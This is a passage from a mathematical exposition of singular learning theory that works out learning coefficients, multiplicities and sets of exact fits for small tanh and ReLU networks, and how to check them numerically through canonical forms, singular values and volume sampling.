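Together with a₂, these replace the four original weights, and the change of coordinates preserves volumes. Next, expand the two tanh curves in powers of h around the average incoming weight. The terms proportional to h cancel, because the average takes the outgoing weights into account. The h² terms add up to a multiple of a₁a₂, and every later term also contains the factor a₁a₂h². The error is therefore

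f(x) − tanh(x) = p · T(x) + q · G(x) + a₁a₂h² · C(x)

where T and G are close to tanh(x) and x/cosh²(x) as before, and C is close to −x² tanh(x)/cosh²(x). The three functions are independent, so near D1 the loss is comparable to

p² + q² + (a₁a₂h²)²

At a point of D1 away from the crossings, neither a₁ nor a₂ is zero, and the last term is comparable to h⁴. K is then below ε only if |h| is below a multiple of ε^(1/4), a much weaker condition than being below a multiple of √ε. The h direction therefore contributes ¼ to λ instead of ½, and λ = ½ + ½ + ¼ = 5/4.

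The difference is large even for moderate steps. At (½, 1, ½, 1), raising both incoming weights by 0.05 gives a loss of about 0.00015. Raising one and lowering the other by 0.05 gives about 0.00000008, nearly 2,000 times less.

Near (1, 1, 0, 1), where D1 crosses the zero-output line O1, a₁ is close to 1 and a₂ is close to 0, so the last term becomes a₂²h⁴. The factor a₂² has λ = ½ and h⁴ has λ = ¼. Their product has the smaller value, ¼, so the total is again 5/4. The drawing method also gives ¼ for this term, since the diagonal enters the region above and to the right of (2, 4) at (4, 4).

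In the square where a₂ and h lie between −1 and 1, the area where |a₂|h² is below δ is 8√δ − 4δ, which is 0.76 for δ = 0.01. This time the formula contains no logarithm. The strip around h = 0 extends √(δ/|a₂|) on each side, so it also widens towards the crossing, but slowly enough that its total area remains approximately proportional to √δ for small δ. The crossing therefore has m = 1, like the rest of D1.

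The symmetries of weight space carry these results over to the other lines and crossings. For comparison, the last row gives the values for a regular model with four weights:

| Part of W0 | Example | K is comparable to | λ | m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zero-output line | (1, 1, 0, 2) | p² + q² + a₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
| zero-input line | (1, 1, 2, 0) | p² + q² + b₂² | 3/2 | 1 |
| crossing of these two | (1, 1, 0, 0) | p² + q² + a₂²b₂² | 3/2 | 2 |
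| duplicate-unit line | (½, 1, ½, 1) | p² + q² + h⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| crossing of a duplicate-unit and a zero-output line | (1, 1, 0, 1) | p² + q² + a₂²h⁴ | 5/4 | 1 |
| regular model with four weights | any fit | four squares | 2 | 1 |

The rank of the Fisher information matrix gives only an upper bound on these values. With d weights and rank r, λ is at most (d + r)/4, because each of the r directions that change the function to first order contributes ½ and each of the others contributes at most ¼. The rank is 2 in the third, fourth and fifth rows, so the bound is 3/2 in all three. Of these, λ equals the bound only at the crossing of a zero-output line and a zero-input line.

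If the prior covers all of these parts, the part with the smallest λ determines the evidence for large n, because the most volume lies close to it. For the two-unit network, the smallest λ is 5/4. A network with one tanh unit fits the same target at isolated points with λ = 1, so the spare unit adds two weights but raises λ by only 1/4. Apart from the remainder, this lowers the evidence by a factor of n^(1/4), which is 10 for n = 10,000. In a regular model, two extra weights would lower it by a factor of n, or 10,000.

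### Kurumadani's counting rule

*Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (Kurumadani, 2026) derives an upper bound on λ that applies at both kinds of crossing. Kurumadani's earlier formula worked only at smooth points of W0, and in some cases it gave values far from the known ones. The new bound covers any number of inputs, hidden units and outputs, and he explains it by analogy with a shopping problem.

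In a network with one input and one output, 2λ is at most the rank of the Fisher information matrix plus the number of items we choose as follows. The items come in groups, and each group has its own power, which is the power with which a spare incoming weight appears in the error. We choose items from the group with the lowest power first, and we may choose a fraction of an item, which counts for the same fraction of its power. We stop when the powers of the chosen items add up to the number of spare incoming weights, or when the number of items reaches the number of spare outgoing weights.

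Two of his cases, P₁ and P₂, match the two crossings when the network has one input, one output and two hidden units, and the target needs one hidden unit. At both points the rank is 2, and the budget and demand are both 1.

P₁ is the point (1, 1, 0, 0), where the first unit fits the target and both weights of the second unit are zero. The first unit's two weights contribute 2 to the upper bound on 2λ. The power series of tanh has only odd terms, so the second unit's output has one coefficient in each of the degrees 1, 3, 5 and so on. With only one unit at zero, the bound counts just the degree-1 coefficient, which contributes 1. So 2λ is at most 2 + 1 = 3, and λ is at most 3/2.

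At the point P₂ = (1, 1, 0, 1), the useful unit's incoming weight can absorb any first-order change, so only terms of order 2, 3, 4 and so on remain. The second-order term adds 1/2 to the bound on 2λ, so 2λ is at most 2.5 and λ is at most 5/4.

These prices also appear in the expansions of the error, which contain a₂b₂ at the first point and a₂h² at the second. Kurumadani gives a condition under which the bound is exact. With a single spare unit, it requires only that b₂ at the first point, and h² at the second, be nonzero whenever the spare incoming weight differs from its value at the point, which is always true. When the bound is exact, m = 2 if the budget runs out just as a shelf becomes empty, and m = 1 otherwise. So m = 2 at P₁ and m = 1 at P₂, as in the table.

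The lower of the two bounds, 5/4, is also the learning coefficient of the whole network. Kurumadani reports that for tanh networks with one input, the lower bound always equals the exact coefficient that Aoyagi found in 2009.

### Do crossings lower λ?

A crossing cannot have a larger λ than the branches that pass through it. Any ball around the crossing contains other points of the branches, so its volume includes the volume near those points. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) states more generally that λ over a region is the smallest of the local values in it. This leaves open whether λ at a crossing is strictly smaller than on all its branches.

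At every crossing in the two-unit network, at least one of the lines through it has a λ as low as the crossing's. λ is 3/2 on a zero-output line, on a zero-input line and at their crossing. Where a duplicate-unit line meets a zero-output line, λ is 5/4, the same as on the duplicate-unit line but lower than on the rest of the zero-output line. The smooth points of D1 also have a lower λ than the crossing at (1, 1, 0, 0), even though that crossing is a singular point of W0 and they are not.

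The same happens when two tanh units fit the zero target. Near the origin, the loss is comparable to P₁² + P₃², where P₁ = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ and P₃ = a₁b₁³ + a₂b₂³. W0 is smooth at points of the sheet b₁ = b₂ = 0 where a₁ and a₂ are nonzero and differ in absolute value. Around such a point, P₃ is a nonzero multiple of b₂³ when P₁ = 0, so the loss is comparable to P₁² + b₂⁶ and λ = ½ + 1/6 = 2/3. At the origin, where many sheets meet, Kurumadani's rule gives a rank of 0 and a capacity of 2, which holds one item of size 1 and a third of an item of size 3. So 2λ = 0 + 1 + 1/3 = 4/3, and λ is again 2/3. At most points of the sheet a₁ = a₂ = 0, λ is 1.

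Some crossings do lower λ. Take the model f(x) = ab(a + b)x with the zero target, whose loss is ⅙a²b²(a + b)². Its W0 consists of three lines through the origin. λ is 1/3 at the origin, because the loss has degree 6 in the weights, and ½ elsewhere on the lines. Every weight setting within about ε^(1/6) of the origin has a loss below ε, and this disc alone has an area proportional to ε^(1/3).

Graziani (2026), in *A note on the learning coefficient of exceptional singularities*, studies λ on the set of functions that a network with polynomial activations can compute, and shows that it need not drop at the set's singular points. Let d be the number of weights minus the number of independent rescalings that leave the function unchanged. At a given function, λ = d/2 if the derivatives of the network's output with respect to the weights have rank d at every real weight setting that computes that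 function, whether or not the function is a singular point. If the rank is lower at any of these settings, λ is less than d/2. His result excludes functions that a smaller network could compute, so it does not cover the targets used here.

The one-weight model whose curve of functions crosses itself at the zero function is a simple example of the first case. Its loss is close to a parabola near each of the two weights that fit the target exactly, so λ = ½ at both. λ is also ½ when the target is a function that the curve passes through only once, with a nonzero derivative.

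## Repeating the calculation with ReLU units

The list of exact fits for tanh came from power series and poles. ReLU has neither because of its kink at zero, but the algebra is shorter. Without a bias, the unit a · ReLU(bx) equals abx for positive x and 0 for negative x if b is positive. If b is negative, it equals abx for negative x and 0 for positive x. The function therefore depends only on ab and the sign of b.

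### One unit without a bias

With the zero target, the unit's output is abx on half of the inputs and 0 on the rest, so its average square is a²b²/6 and

K = a²b²/12

for all a and b. W0 is the cross ab = 0 again, with λ = ½ everywhere and m = 2 at the origin. The loss here is a polynomial even though ReLU is not analytic.

With the target ReLU(x), the sign of b matters:

K = (ab − 1)²/12 for b ≥ 0, and K = (a²b² + 1)/12 for b ≤ 0

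The loss is at least 1/12 when b is negative, so W0 is the half of the hyperbola ab = 1 where b is positive. It is a smooth curve with λ = ½ and m = 1 at every point. A tanh unit fits the target tanh(x) exactly at only two points, (a, b) = (1, 1) and (−1, −1). The ReLU unit has infinitely many exact fits to ReLU(x), but none with negative weights, because ReLU(−x) is not −ReLU(x).

The curve exists because ReLU(sz) = s · ReLU(z) for every positive s. Multiplying the incoming weight by s and dividing the outgoing weight by s leaves the function unchanged, so (1, 1), (½, 2) and (0.01, 100) all compute ReLU(x). Differentiating the output at (a/s, sb) with respect to s, at s = 1, gives

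b · ∂f/∂b − a · ∂f/∂a = 0

Murfet and colleagues prove this identity for every hidden unit of a ReLU network of any depth, including the unit's bias and all its incoming and outgoing weights. Their result on degenerate Fisher matrices follows from it. In the two-weight case, the matrix has b²/6 and a²/6 on the diagonal and ab/6 elsewhere. Its eigenvalue is zero in the direction (a, −b), which runs along the curve, and (a² + b²)/6 in the direction across it. The second eigenvalue is 0.33 at (1, 1) and 16.7 at (0.1, 10), so the valley is much steeper where the weights are very unequal. Murfet and colleagues conclude that the Laplace approximation is never appropriate at an exact fit of a ReLU network, because it divides by the determinant of the matrix of second derivatives, which is zero there.

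Each hidden unit has its own rescaling, so the number of independent directions in which a ReLU network's function can change is at most the number of weights minus the number of hidden units. Grohs and Trödler cite this bound. For a tanh network, the number of independent directions equals the number of weights at almost every weight setting.

### A solution set with ends

Two units have four weights, but fixing both outgoing weights at 1 leaves a network that fits on paper, ReLU(w₁x) + ReLU(w₂x). Let the target again be ReLU(x). A unit with a negative incoming weight has a positive output at negative x, and the other unit cannot cancel it, so neither weight can be negative. Two nonnegative weights give (w₁ + w₂) · ReLU(x). W0 is therefore the segment w₁ + w₂ = 1 between (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the loss has a different formula in each quadrant:

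| Signs of the weights | 12K |
|---|---|
| w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≥ 0 | (w₁ + w₂ − 1)² |
| w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ ≥ 0 | w₁² + (w₂ − 1)² |
| w₁ ≥ 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | (w₁ − 1)² + w₂² |
| w₁ ≤ 0, w₂ ≤ 0 | (w₁ + w₂)² + 1 |

Both endpoints are singular points, although no branches of the set cross there. Exact fits approach (0, 1) from the direction (1, −1) but not from the opposite direction, whereas points on a smooth curve would approach it from both.

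The segment is not a real analytic set, because no analytic function has exactly this segment as its zeros. Along the line w₁ + w₂ = 1, an analytic function of the two weights becomes an analytic function of w₁ alone. If it is zero for w₁ between 0 and 1, it is zero for every w₁, so it is also zero at (−1, 2), which is outside the segment and has loss 1/6.

It is instead a semialgebraic set, meaning that it can be described by finitely many polynomial equations and inequalities, here w₁ + w₂ = 1, w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0. Grohs and Trödler define the broader class of semianalytic sets in the same way, but with analytic functions in place of polynomials and a description that can differ near each point. For a ReLU network with inputs uniform on [−1, 1] and a target that another ReLU network computes, W0 is always semialgebraic. This is because the condition "f(x) = t(x) for every x in [−1, 1]" involves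 only polynomials and inequalities, and the Tarski–Seidenberg theorem lets us eliminate x from any such condition.

A set described using an inequality can still be analytic. For example, the half hyperbola ab = 1, b > 0 is the set of zeros of the analytic function a + b − √((a − b)² + 4). That curve extends to infinity in both directions, whereas the segment has endpoints.

### Does the end of the segment attract more volume?

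At each end of the segment, one of the two units is switched off. In a contour plot of K, the valley looks slightly wider at the ends, which suggests that these simpler solutions are favoured. We can test this directly with the formulas.

Let δ = √(12ε). The weights with loss below ε form a band with a half-disc of radius δ beyond each end. The band lies in the positive quadrant between the lines w₁ + w₂ = 1 − δ and w₁ + w₂ = 1 + δ. It has area 2δ, and the two half-discs together have area πδ². Measured at right angles to the segment, the low-loss region is 1.41δ wide in the middle and 1.71δ wide at an end, or 21% more. But this wider part is only about δ long, and its length and width both shrink as ε falls.

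The table gives the area with loss below ε inside a disc of radius 0.2, centred on the middle of the segment or on one end:

| ε | Around (½, ½) | Around (0, 1) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0195 | 0.0117 | 60% |
| 0.000001 | 0.00196 | 0.00100 | 51% |

The ratio tends to one half because the disc around the end contains only half as much of the segment. The area is larger at the end only if the disc's radius is less than about 1.2δ, and then only slightly. Both points have λ = ½ and m = 1.

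The guess is partly right when data are limited. Suppose each weight setting counts in proportion to e^(−nK), as it roughly does in Bayesian inference with a flat prior and n data points. The two caps beyond the ends then hold a share y/(1 + y) of the total, where y = √(12π/n). That is about 38% for n = 100, 6% for n = 10,000 and 0.6% for n = 1,000,000. The preference for switching a unit off is therefore a small-sample effect that λ does not capture.

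### Two units with all four weights free

Now let the outgoing weights vary as well. Let R be the sum of aᵢbᵢ over the units with positive incoming weights, and L the same sum over the units with negative ones. The network's output is Rx for positive x and Lx for negative x, so for the target ReLU(x)

K = ((R − 1)² + L²)/12

and the exact fits have R = 1 and L = 0.

If both incoming weights are positive, L is automatically zero and the only remaining equation is a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1. Its solutions form a three-dimensional piece of the four-dimensional weight space. Each unit then computes a multiple of ReLU(x), so both can contribute to fitting the target whatever the sizes of their incoming weights, whereas two tanh units can do so only if their incoming weights are equal up to sign.

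If b₁ is positive and b₂ is negative, the first unit is active only for positive inputs and the second only for negative inputs. Then R = 1 requires a₁b₁ = 1, and L = 0 requires a₂ = 0. The solutions form a two-dimensional sheet on which b₁ and b₂ can take any values with these signs. Exchanging the units gives a second sheet. There are no solutions if neither incoming weight is positive.

What remains is b₂ = 0 with b₁ positive. The second unit is then silent, so a₁b₁ = 1 and a₂ is free. These fits are the edge where the three-dimensional piece stops. The sheet with b₂ < 0 reaches this edge only where a₂ = 0, along the curve

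a₁b₁ = 1, a₂ = b₂ = 0

Each sheet touches the three-dimensional piece along a curve of this kind, and W0 is connected.

The edge shows again that W0 is not an analytic set. The surface a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1 continues smoothly past b₂ = 0, so an analytic function that is zero on the part with b₂ ≥ 0 must also be zero just beyond it. But on the surface just beyond b₂ = 0, R is 1 − a₂b₂ and L is a₂b₂, so the loss is a₂²b₂²/6, which is positive unless a₂ = 0.

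To find λ near the edge, we can split a small ball into the half with b₂ ≥ 0 and the half with b₂ ≤ 0. The loss K is a polynomial on each half, and Graziani uses a definition of λ that applies to any closed and bounded region of this kind. Where b₂ ≥ 0, K is (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ − 1)²/12 and λ = ½. Where b₂ ≤ 0, K is ((a₁b₁ − 1)² + a₂²b₂²)/12 and λ = ½ + ½ = 1. The volume of low-loss weights in the ball is the sum of the volumes in the two halves, so the smaller λ, ½, determines the rate.

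| Part of W0 | Conditions | Dimension | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| three-dimensional piece | b₁, b₂ > 0; a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ = 1 | 3 | ½ |
| its edge | b₂ = 0; a₁b₁ = 1; a₂ ≠ 0 | 2 | ½ |
| sheet | b₂ < 0; a₂ = 0; a₁b₁ = 1 | 2 | 1 |
| curve where sheet and edge meet | a₂ = b₂ = 0; a₁b₁ = 1 | 1 | ½ |

The multiplicity m is 1 throughout. Points on the sheet and the three-dimensional piece are smooth, while points on the edge and the curve are singular. As with the segment, the edge has the same λ as the interior but about half as much volume nearby.

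The smallest value, ½, is also the value for a single ReLU unit with this target, so adding the spare unit and its two weights leaves λ unchanged. Adding a spare tanh unit raised λ from 1 to 5/4.

### A bias, and units that never switch on

A hidden bias c changes the picture when the inputs are bounded. The unit a · ReLU(bx + c) outputs zero on [−1, 1] if a = 0, or if bx + c is never positive there. Since bx + c is a straight line, it is enough to check the two ends, b + c ≤ 0 and −b + c ≤ 0. For the zero target,

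W0 = {a = 0} ∪ {c ≤ −|b|}

The set a = 0 is a plane, while the other set is a solid wedge. The point a = 5, b = 1, c = −2, for example, is in the wedge's interior, so all three weights can change slightly in any direction and the output stays exactly zero.

*Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (2020) calls a ReLU unit dead if it maps all the data to a constant. Inside the wedge the constant is zero, and so are the derivatives of the output with respect to the unit's weights, so gradient descent cannot move the unit. The wedge takes up a quarter of all directions in the (b, c) plane, so if b and c are drawn independently from the same normal distribution centred on zero, each unit has a 25% chance of starting out dead. With two inputs, each in [−1, 1], the condition for a dead unit becomes c ≤ −|b₁| − |b₂| and the chance falls to about 11%. However, the same paper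 recounts an argument that the probability of a whole network starting out dead tends to 1 as layers are added.

An analytic loss could not have a solid region of exact fits unless it were zero everywhere. To see how the ReLU loss manages it, fix b = 1. The unit is then active for x above −c, and for c between −1 and 1

K = ¼a²∫₋c¹ (x + c)² dx = a²(1 + c)³/12

For c below −1, K is 0. At c = −1 the value, slope and second derivative are zero in both formulas, but the third derivative jumps from 0 to a²/2. The power series of K at any point with c < −1 is zero, so it can't be used to predict that the loss starts to rise at c = −1.

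Inside the wedge, every weight in a small enough ball has zero loss, so the volume of nearby weights with loss below ε stays constant as ε falls. The volume is proportional to ε⁰, so λ = 0. λ is also 0 on the wedge's boundary, because part of every ball around a boundary point lies in the wedge. The theorem that λ is a positive rational number does not apply here, because it requires the loss to be analytic and, as Kurumadani states it, not identically zero near the point. On the part of the plane a = 0 outside the wedge, K is a² times a positive number, so λ = ½.

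In Bayesian inference, λ = 0 means that the penalty for not knowing the weights stops growing with the amount of data. Under a flat prior on the cube where a, b and c lie between −1 and 1, the wedge has probability 1/4, and every weight setting in it gives the data the same probability as the true function does. The evidence is therefore at least a quarter of that probability, whatever the data, so the penalty is at most ln 4 ≈ 1.4 for every n. For the tanh unit with the zero target, the corresponding term was ½ ln n, minus a smaller term if the prior covers the crossing.

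*Bayesian Free Energy of Deep ReLU Neural Network in Overparametrized Cases* (2023) uses a general inequality of this kind. The average negative log evidence is at most nS − ln(∫ e^(−nK) × prior), where S is the average negative log-probability of a data point under the true distribution and the integral runs over any chosen region inside the prior's support. The inequality holds for every n and does not require the loss to be analytic, so it gives upper bounds for ReLU networks where the usual theory does not strictly apply. Integrating over the wedge gives the upper bound nS + ln 4.

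Never-active units also help when the target is ReLU(x). One unit with a bias fits this target exactly only if ab = 1, b > 0 and c = 0. Errors in ab and in c both change the output to first order, so λ = 1. Adding a second unit that never switches on leaves λ at 1.

### Every way to compute the same function

In a network with one input, hidden biases and an output bias d, each unit with a and b nonzero bends the function at one point, x = −c/b, where the slope increases by a|b|. Two such networks compute the same function for every real x exactly when their total slope changes agree at every bend and they have the same slope and height to the left of all the bends. With more inputs the bends become lines or planes, but the comparison is similar. If the target has no redundant units and no two of its units bend at the same place, there are four ways to change the weights without changing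 the function.

- **Rescaling.** Any positive factor can move from a unit's outgoing weight to its incoming weight and bias.
- **Permutation.** The units can change places.
- **Orientation reversal.** Changing the signs of b and c leaves a unit's bend and its slope change alone, but it removes a straight line from the output, since ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z) = z. If several units are reversed together and their products ab add up to zero, the lines add up to a constant, which the output bias can absorb.
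- **Spare units.** A unit that the target does not need has a zero incoming or outgoing weight, or it shares a bend with another unit and the slope changes add up to the right total.

Orientation reversal replaces the sign flip of tanh units, which is available for each unit separately. An example is

ReLU(x − ½) + ReLU(−x − ½) + 1 = ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(½ + x)

On the left, both units are off between −½ and ½, and the bias supplies the constant 1. On the right, both are on over that interval and their slopes cancel.

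The list is complete for inputs from the whole line. On [−1, 1] it leaves out the never-active units, and also some fits with units that are always on. For example,

ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(−x) − 2

equals ReLU(x) at every input in [−1, 1]. The first unit acts as a plain straight line there, which is what a single reversed unit needs to make up the difference. At x = −3 the formula gives 1 and the target is 0. The second unit does bend at the same point as the target, but the first bends at x = −2 and has no counterpart in the target.

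### Aoyagi's formula for λ

Aoyagi (2025) gives a formula for λ in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and any number of inputs and outputs. A ReLU network is linear on each region of inputs where the same units are active, and the derivation uses this. Aoyagi first removes every unit that stays off for all inputs at all nearby weights. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are both positive, for instance, a unit that computes ReLU(−x₁ − x₂ − 1) is removed. The remaining units are then divided into groups, and each group is treated as a linear network, one with no activation function, for which Aoyagi had already found λ. The λ of the ReLU network is the sum of the groups' λ values.

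The formula reproduces the values found above for two units without biases. When both incoming weights are positive, the units form one group that computes (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂)x, and a linear network with one input, one output and a nonzero target slope has λ = ½. When b₂ is negative, there are two groups, and each contributes ½. Around a point on the curve where a₂ = b₂ = 0, the grouping depends on the sign of b₂, so we have to apply the formula to each half of the ball separately.

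Biases make the problem harder because they let the bends move. Suppose two units each supply half of ReLU(x), with a₁ = a₂ = ½, b₁ = b₂ = 1 and no biases. If their bends then move apart to −h/2 and h/2, the function changes only between the bends, by a tent of height h/4, and the loss is h³/192. Near this point K is comparable to p² + q² + |h|³, where p and q are the errors in the slope and height to the right of the bends. The two squares contribute ½ each and the cubic term contributes ⅓, so λ = 4/3, whereas Aoyagi's formula gives 1. The proof of that formula compares the loss with a sum of squares on each region, using constants that depend on the region's size, but the region between the bends shrinks to nothing as h goes to zero.

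The value for the whole network is still 1. Exact fits with a spare unit that is never active attain this value. No exact fit has a lower value, because each one has a unit that bends at zero, and changing either that unit's slope or the position of its bend changes the function to first order.

Aoyagi concludes that ReLU networks have the same learning coefficients as linear networks. Aoyagi had earlier found that λ falls as layers are added to a linear network, and presents this as one reason why depth helps. But the ReLU theorem covers only one hidden layer, so applying the argument to deeper ReLU networks is an extrapolation from linear ones.

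Murfet and colleagues note that, strictly, λ is undefined for a ReLU network because K may not be analytic. In experiments, they compare ReLU with SiLU, an analytic function that can be made very close to it. For networks with two inputs, five hidden units and 21 weights, and targets that need three, four or five units, they estimate λ at between 0.52 and 0.56 for both activations. This agreement supports the view that the kink in ReLU matters little.

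When the target needs all five units, each unit bends along a different line, and its two incoming weights and bias change the function in three independent ways. With the output bias, that makes 16 directions that change the function to first order. K has second derivatives at these fits, and their matrix has rank 16, so K rises like a sum of 16 squares. Each square contributes ½ to λ, so λ is 8. The estimates are lower than this. Murfet and colleagues mention that a loss made of squares would give 8, and take the gap as evidence that K is not of that form. The low estimates more likely come from the sampling method or from the sample size of 1,000.

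## Checking the solution set by computer

Murfet and colleagues estimated λ for small ReLU networks by sampling and got values near 0.5 where the algebra gives 8. A numerical method therefore needs a test case with a known answer, such as the network of two tanh units with the target tanh(x), for which we know the 12 lines of exact fits and the Fisher rank and λ at every point on them. If a program's results disagree with the list of lines, the mistake may be in the algebra rather than the program.

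### Membership: reducing a network to a standard form

Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that turns any weight setting into a standard form without changing its function. Two settings compute the same function exactly when their standard forms are identical. The setting (1, 1, 0, 0) is already in standard form, so a setting belongs to W0 if the algorithm turns it into (1, 1, 0, 0). Without biases, the steps are:

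1. Remove. If a unit has a = 0 or b = 0, set both its weights to zero.
2. Merge. If two units have the same b, add one unit's outgoing weight to the other's and set the first unit's weights to zero. If their incoming weights are opposite, subtract instead of adding. Repeat steps 1 and 2 until neither applies.
3. Fix signs. If a remaining unit has a negative b, change the sign of both its weights.
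4. Sort the units by decreasing b.

Here are the steps for three settings:

| Step | (3, 1, 2, −1) | (0, 5, −1, −1) | (0.8, 2, −0.2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | no change | (0, 0, −1, −1) | no change |
| Merge | (0, 0, −1, −1) | no change | no change |
| Fix signs | (0, 0, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 1, 1) | no change |
| Sort | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 1, 0, 0) | (−0.2, 3, 0.8, 2) |

The first two settings lie on the lines D4 and O4. The third matches the target's coefficients of x and x³ but not of x⁵, and the algorithm correctly rejects it. Steps 1 and 2 have to be repeated because a merger can create a new silent unit. For example, merging the units of (2, 1, −2, 1) leaves a unit with outgoing weight 0, and removing that unit gives (0, 0, 0, 0), the standard form of the zero function.

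Rüger and Ossen published an algorithm in 1997 that only flips signs and sorts. This is enough when no unit is redundant, but it would turn the first two settings into (3, 1, −2, 1) and (0, 5, 1, 1), which look unrelated. Removing and merging units first leaves a network without redundant units. By Sussmann's theorem, any equivalent network without redundant units then differs from it only by swaps and flips.

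Running the algorithm backwards produces all of W0. Farrugia-Roberts lists every combination of ways the units can pass through the algorithm and shows that each combination gives one piece of the set. For two units and a one-unit target, there are five ways to assign roles to the units and four choices of signs, so there are 20 combinations. Four of the five assignments leave one unit spare, and its sign doesn't matter, so their 16 combinations give only 8 different lines. The fifth merges both units and gives 4 more, for a total of 12, which matches the hand calculation.

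The algorithm compares numbers exactly, which can fail in floating-point arithmetic. In standard double precision, 0.1 + 0.2 is not equal to 0.3, so two units with outgoing weights 0.1 and 0.2 would not match a single unit of weight 0.3. Training also stops near W0 rather than on it. Applying a tolerance to the weights does not reliably fix this. At (1, 1, 1000, 0.001), for example, the second incoming weight is nearly zero, but the unit computes almost exactly x, and removing the unit would turn a bad fit into a perfect one.

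Measuring how much the function changes is safer. In *Active Learning in Multilayer Perceptrons*, Fukumizu removes a unit during training if its squared contribution to the output, averaged over the inputs, is below A/N, where N is the number of training examples and A is a constant. He merges two units if replacing one by the other changes the output by less than the same amount. For the second unit of (1, 1, 1000, 0.001), the average squared contribution is 0.33, so it stays. For the second unit of (1, 1, 0.001, 5), it is 0.0000008, so the unit is removed unless the data set is very large. Farrugia-Roberts does not measure how far a setting is from the nearest redundant one, and leaves that related problem to future work.

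### Rank: singular values of the output derivatives

Choose some inputs, and for each one write down a row with the four derivatives of the output:

tanh(b₁x), a₁x/cosh²(b₁x), tanh(b₂x), a₂x/cosh²(b₂x)

The rank of this matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which any linear algebra package can compute. The singular values measure how strongly the outputs respond to weight changes in four perpendicular directions, and a zero means that a change in that direction leaves the outputs unchanged to first order. Averaging the outer product of each row with itself gives an estimate of the Fisher information matrix, which has the same rank if there are enough inputs. Working with the rows directly is better, because forming the products squares the singular values and pushes small ones below the computer's precision.

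With the inputs ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, the results are:

| Weights | Position | Singular values | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 2) | no redundant unit | 2.1, 0.22, 0.034, 0.0015 | 4 |
| (1, 1, 0, 2) | zero-output line O1 | 2.1, 0.14, 0.018, 0 | 3 |
| (1, 1, 2, 0) | zero-input line I1 | 3.0, 0.21, 0.0050, 0 | 3 |
| (½, 1, ½, 1) | duplicate-unit line D1 | 1.7, 0.096, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (1, 1, 0, 1) | crossing of O1 and D1 | 1.8, 0.13, 0, 0 | 2 |
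| (1, 1, 0, 0) | crossing of O1 and I1 | 1.4, 0.12, 0, 0 | 2 |
| (½, 0.95, ½, 1.05) | close to D1, not on it | 1.7, 0.097, 0.0015, 0.0000009 | 4 |

The rank depends on redundancy, not on the target. The rank is also 3 at the weights (2, 1, 0, 3), although they compute 2 tanh(x) and are not in W0.

Grohs and Trödler prove that, for tanh networks of any depth with a bias in every unit, the rank is full exactly when no hidden unit is redundant. Fukumizu stated the corresponding theorem for one hidden layer of logistic units in the 1990s. Grohs and Trödler disclose that a language model sketched the proof of their main lemma for deeper networks, and that they then developed and verified it. They supplied the proof for one hidden layer themselves, and that proof is enough for the two-unit network.

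The two-unit network here has no biases, so a silent unit has one free weight. In their setting, with biases and one input, it has two. The rule still holds. Without redundant units, the seven derivatives of the network with biases are independent at zero bias, so the four that belong to the network without biases are independent too. With a redundant unit, one of the four is zero or two are proportional, so they are dependent.

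Their result on inputs gives the number of rows to use. For a network with P weights, almost every choice of 2P + 1 inputs gives a matrix that has full rank at all non-redundant settings at once. Their general argument also applies without biases, where P = 4, so nine inputs are enough. For one given setting, four randomly chosen inputs are almost always enough.

Evenly spaced inputs can make the computed rank too low. All four derivatives are odd functions of x, so the row for −x is minus the row for x, and the row for 0 is zero. The five inputs −1, −½, 0, ½ and 1 therefore give at most two independent rows. This limits the rank to 2 at every weight setting, so the whole weight space looks like a duplicate-unit line. Drawing the inputs at random avoids this.

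The other risk is the tolerance below which the software treats a singular value as zero. If it is 0.1% of the largest value, the computed rank at (1, 1, 1, 2) is 3 instead of 4. A very small tolerance can also give a misleading answer when weights are nearly redundant. Close to the middle of D1, the third singular value is proportional to the gap between the incoming weights, and the fourth to the cube of the gap. For a gap of 0.0001, they are about 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻¹⁵. NumPy's default tolerance, which is also about 10⁻¹⁵ here, gives rank 3, although the true rank is 4 at the point itself and 2 on the nearby line.

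It helps to print all the singular values and look for a large gap. On O1 the third computed value is 0.018 and the fourth is around 10⁻¹⁶. Inputs spread over a wider range also help, because tanh functions that are independent on [−1, 1] are still independent on the whole line and differ more there. With the inputs ½, 1, 2 and 3, the product of the four singular values at (1, 1, 1, 2) is about 30 times larger than in the table.

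The rank can't distinguish a crossing from a smooth point of a duplicate-unit line at any tolerance, because the true rank is 2 at both the crossing (1, 1, 0, 1) and the smooth point (½, 1, ½, 1). We can distinguish them by computing the loss K around a small circle centred at the point, in the plane of the two directions with singular value zero. At the crossing, K is zero at four points of the circle, two on each line, while at the smooth point it is zero at only two. This works because the branches are straight lines in that plane. If they were curved, we would also have to minimise K over the remaining directions at each point of the circle.

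### Volume: counting random weights with a small loss

We can estimate λ by drawing many random weight settings from a small region around an exact fit, computing K for each, and recording the share with K below each of several thresholds ε. If the share is proportional to ε^λ, a plot of log(share) against log(ε) is a straight line with slope λ.

The easiest test freezes the first unit at (1, 1) and draws a₂ and b₂ uniformly from the square between −1 and 1. The loss is then that of a single tanh unit with the zero target, so we should find λ = ½ and m = 2. The exact formula for K gives these shares:

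| ε | Share with K < ε | Slope from the row above | Slope after dividing the share by ln(1/ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻² | 0.61 | | |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.118 | 0.36 | 0.51 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.0174 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻⁸ | 0.00230 | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.000287 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

Someone who didn't know about the logarithm would estimate λ as 0.4 or 0.45. A million draws give about 287 hits at the last threshold, so the last slope is uncertain by about 0.014, which is too much to detect the slow rise from 0.44 to 0.45. The last column recovers ½, but only by assuming m = 2. A control that draws b₂ between 2 and 4, away from the crossing, is more convincing because its slope is ½ at all small thresholds without any correction.

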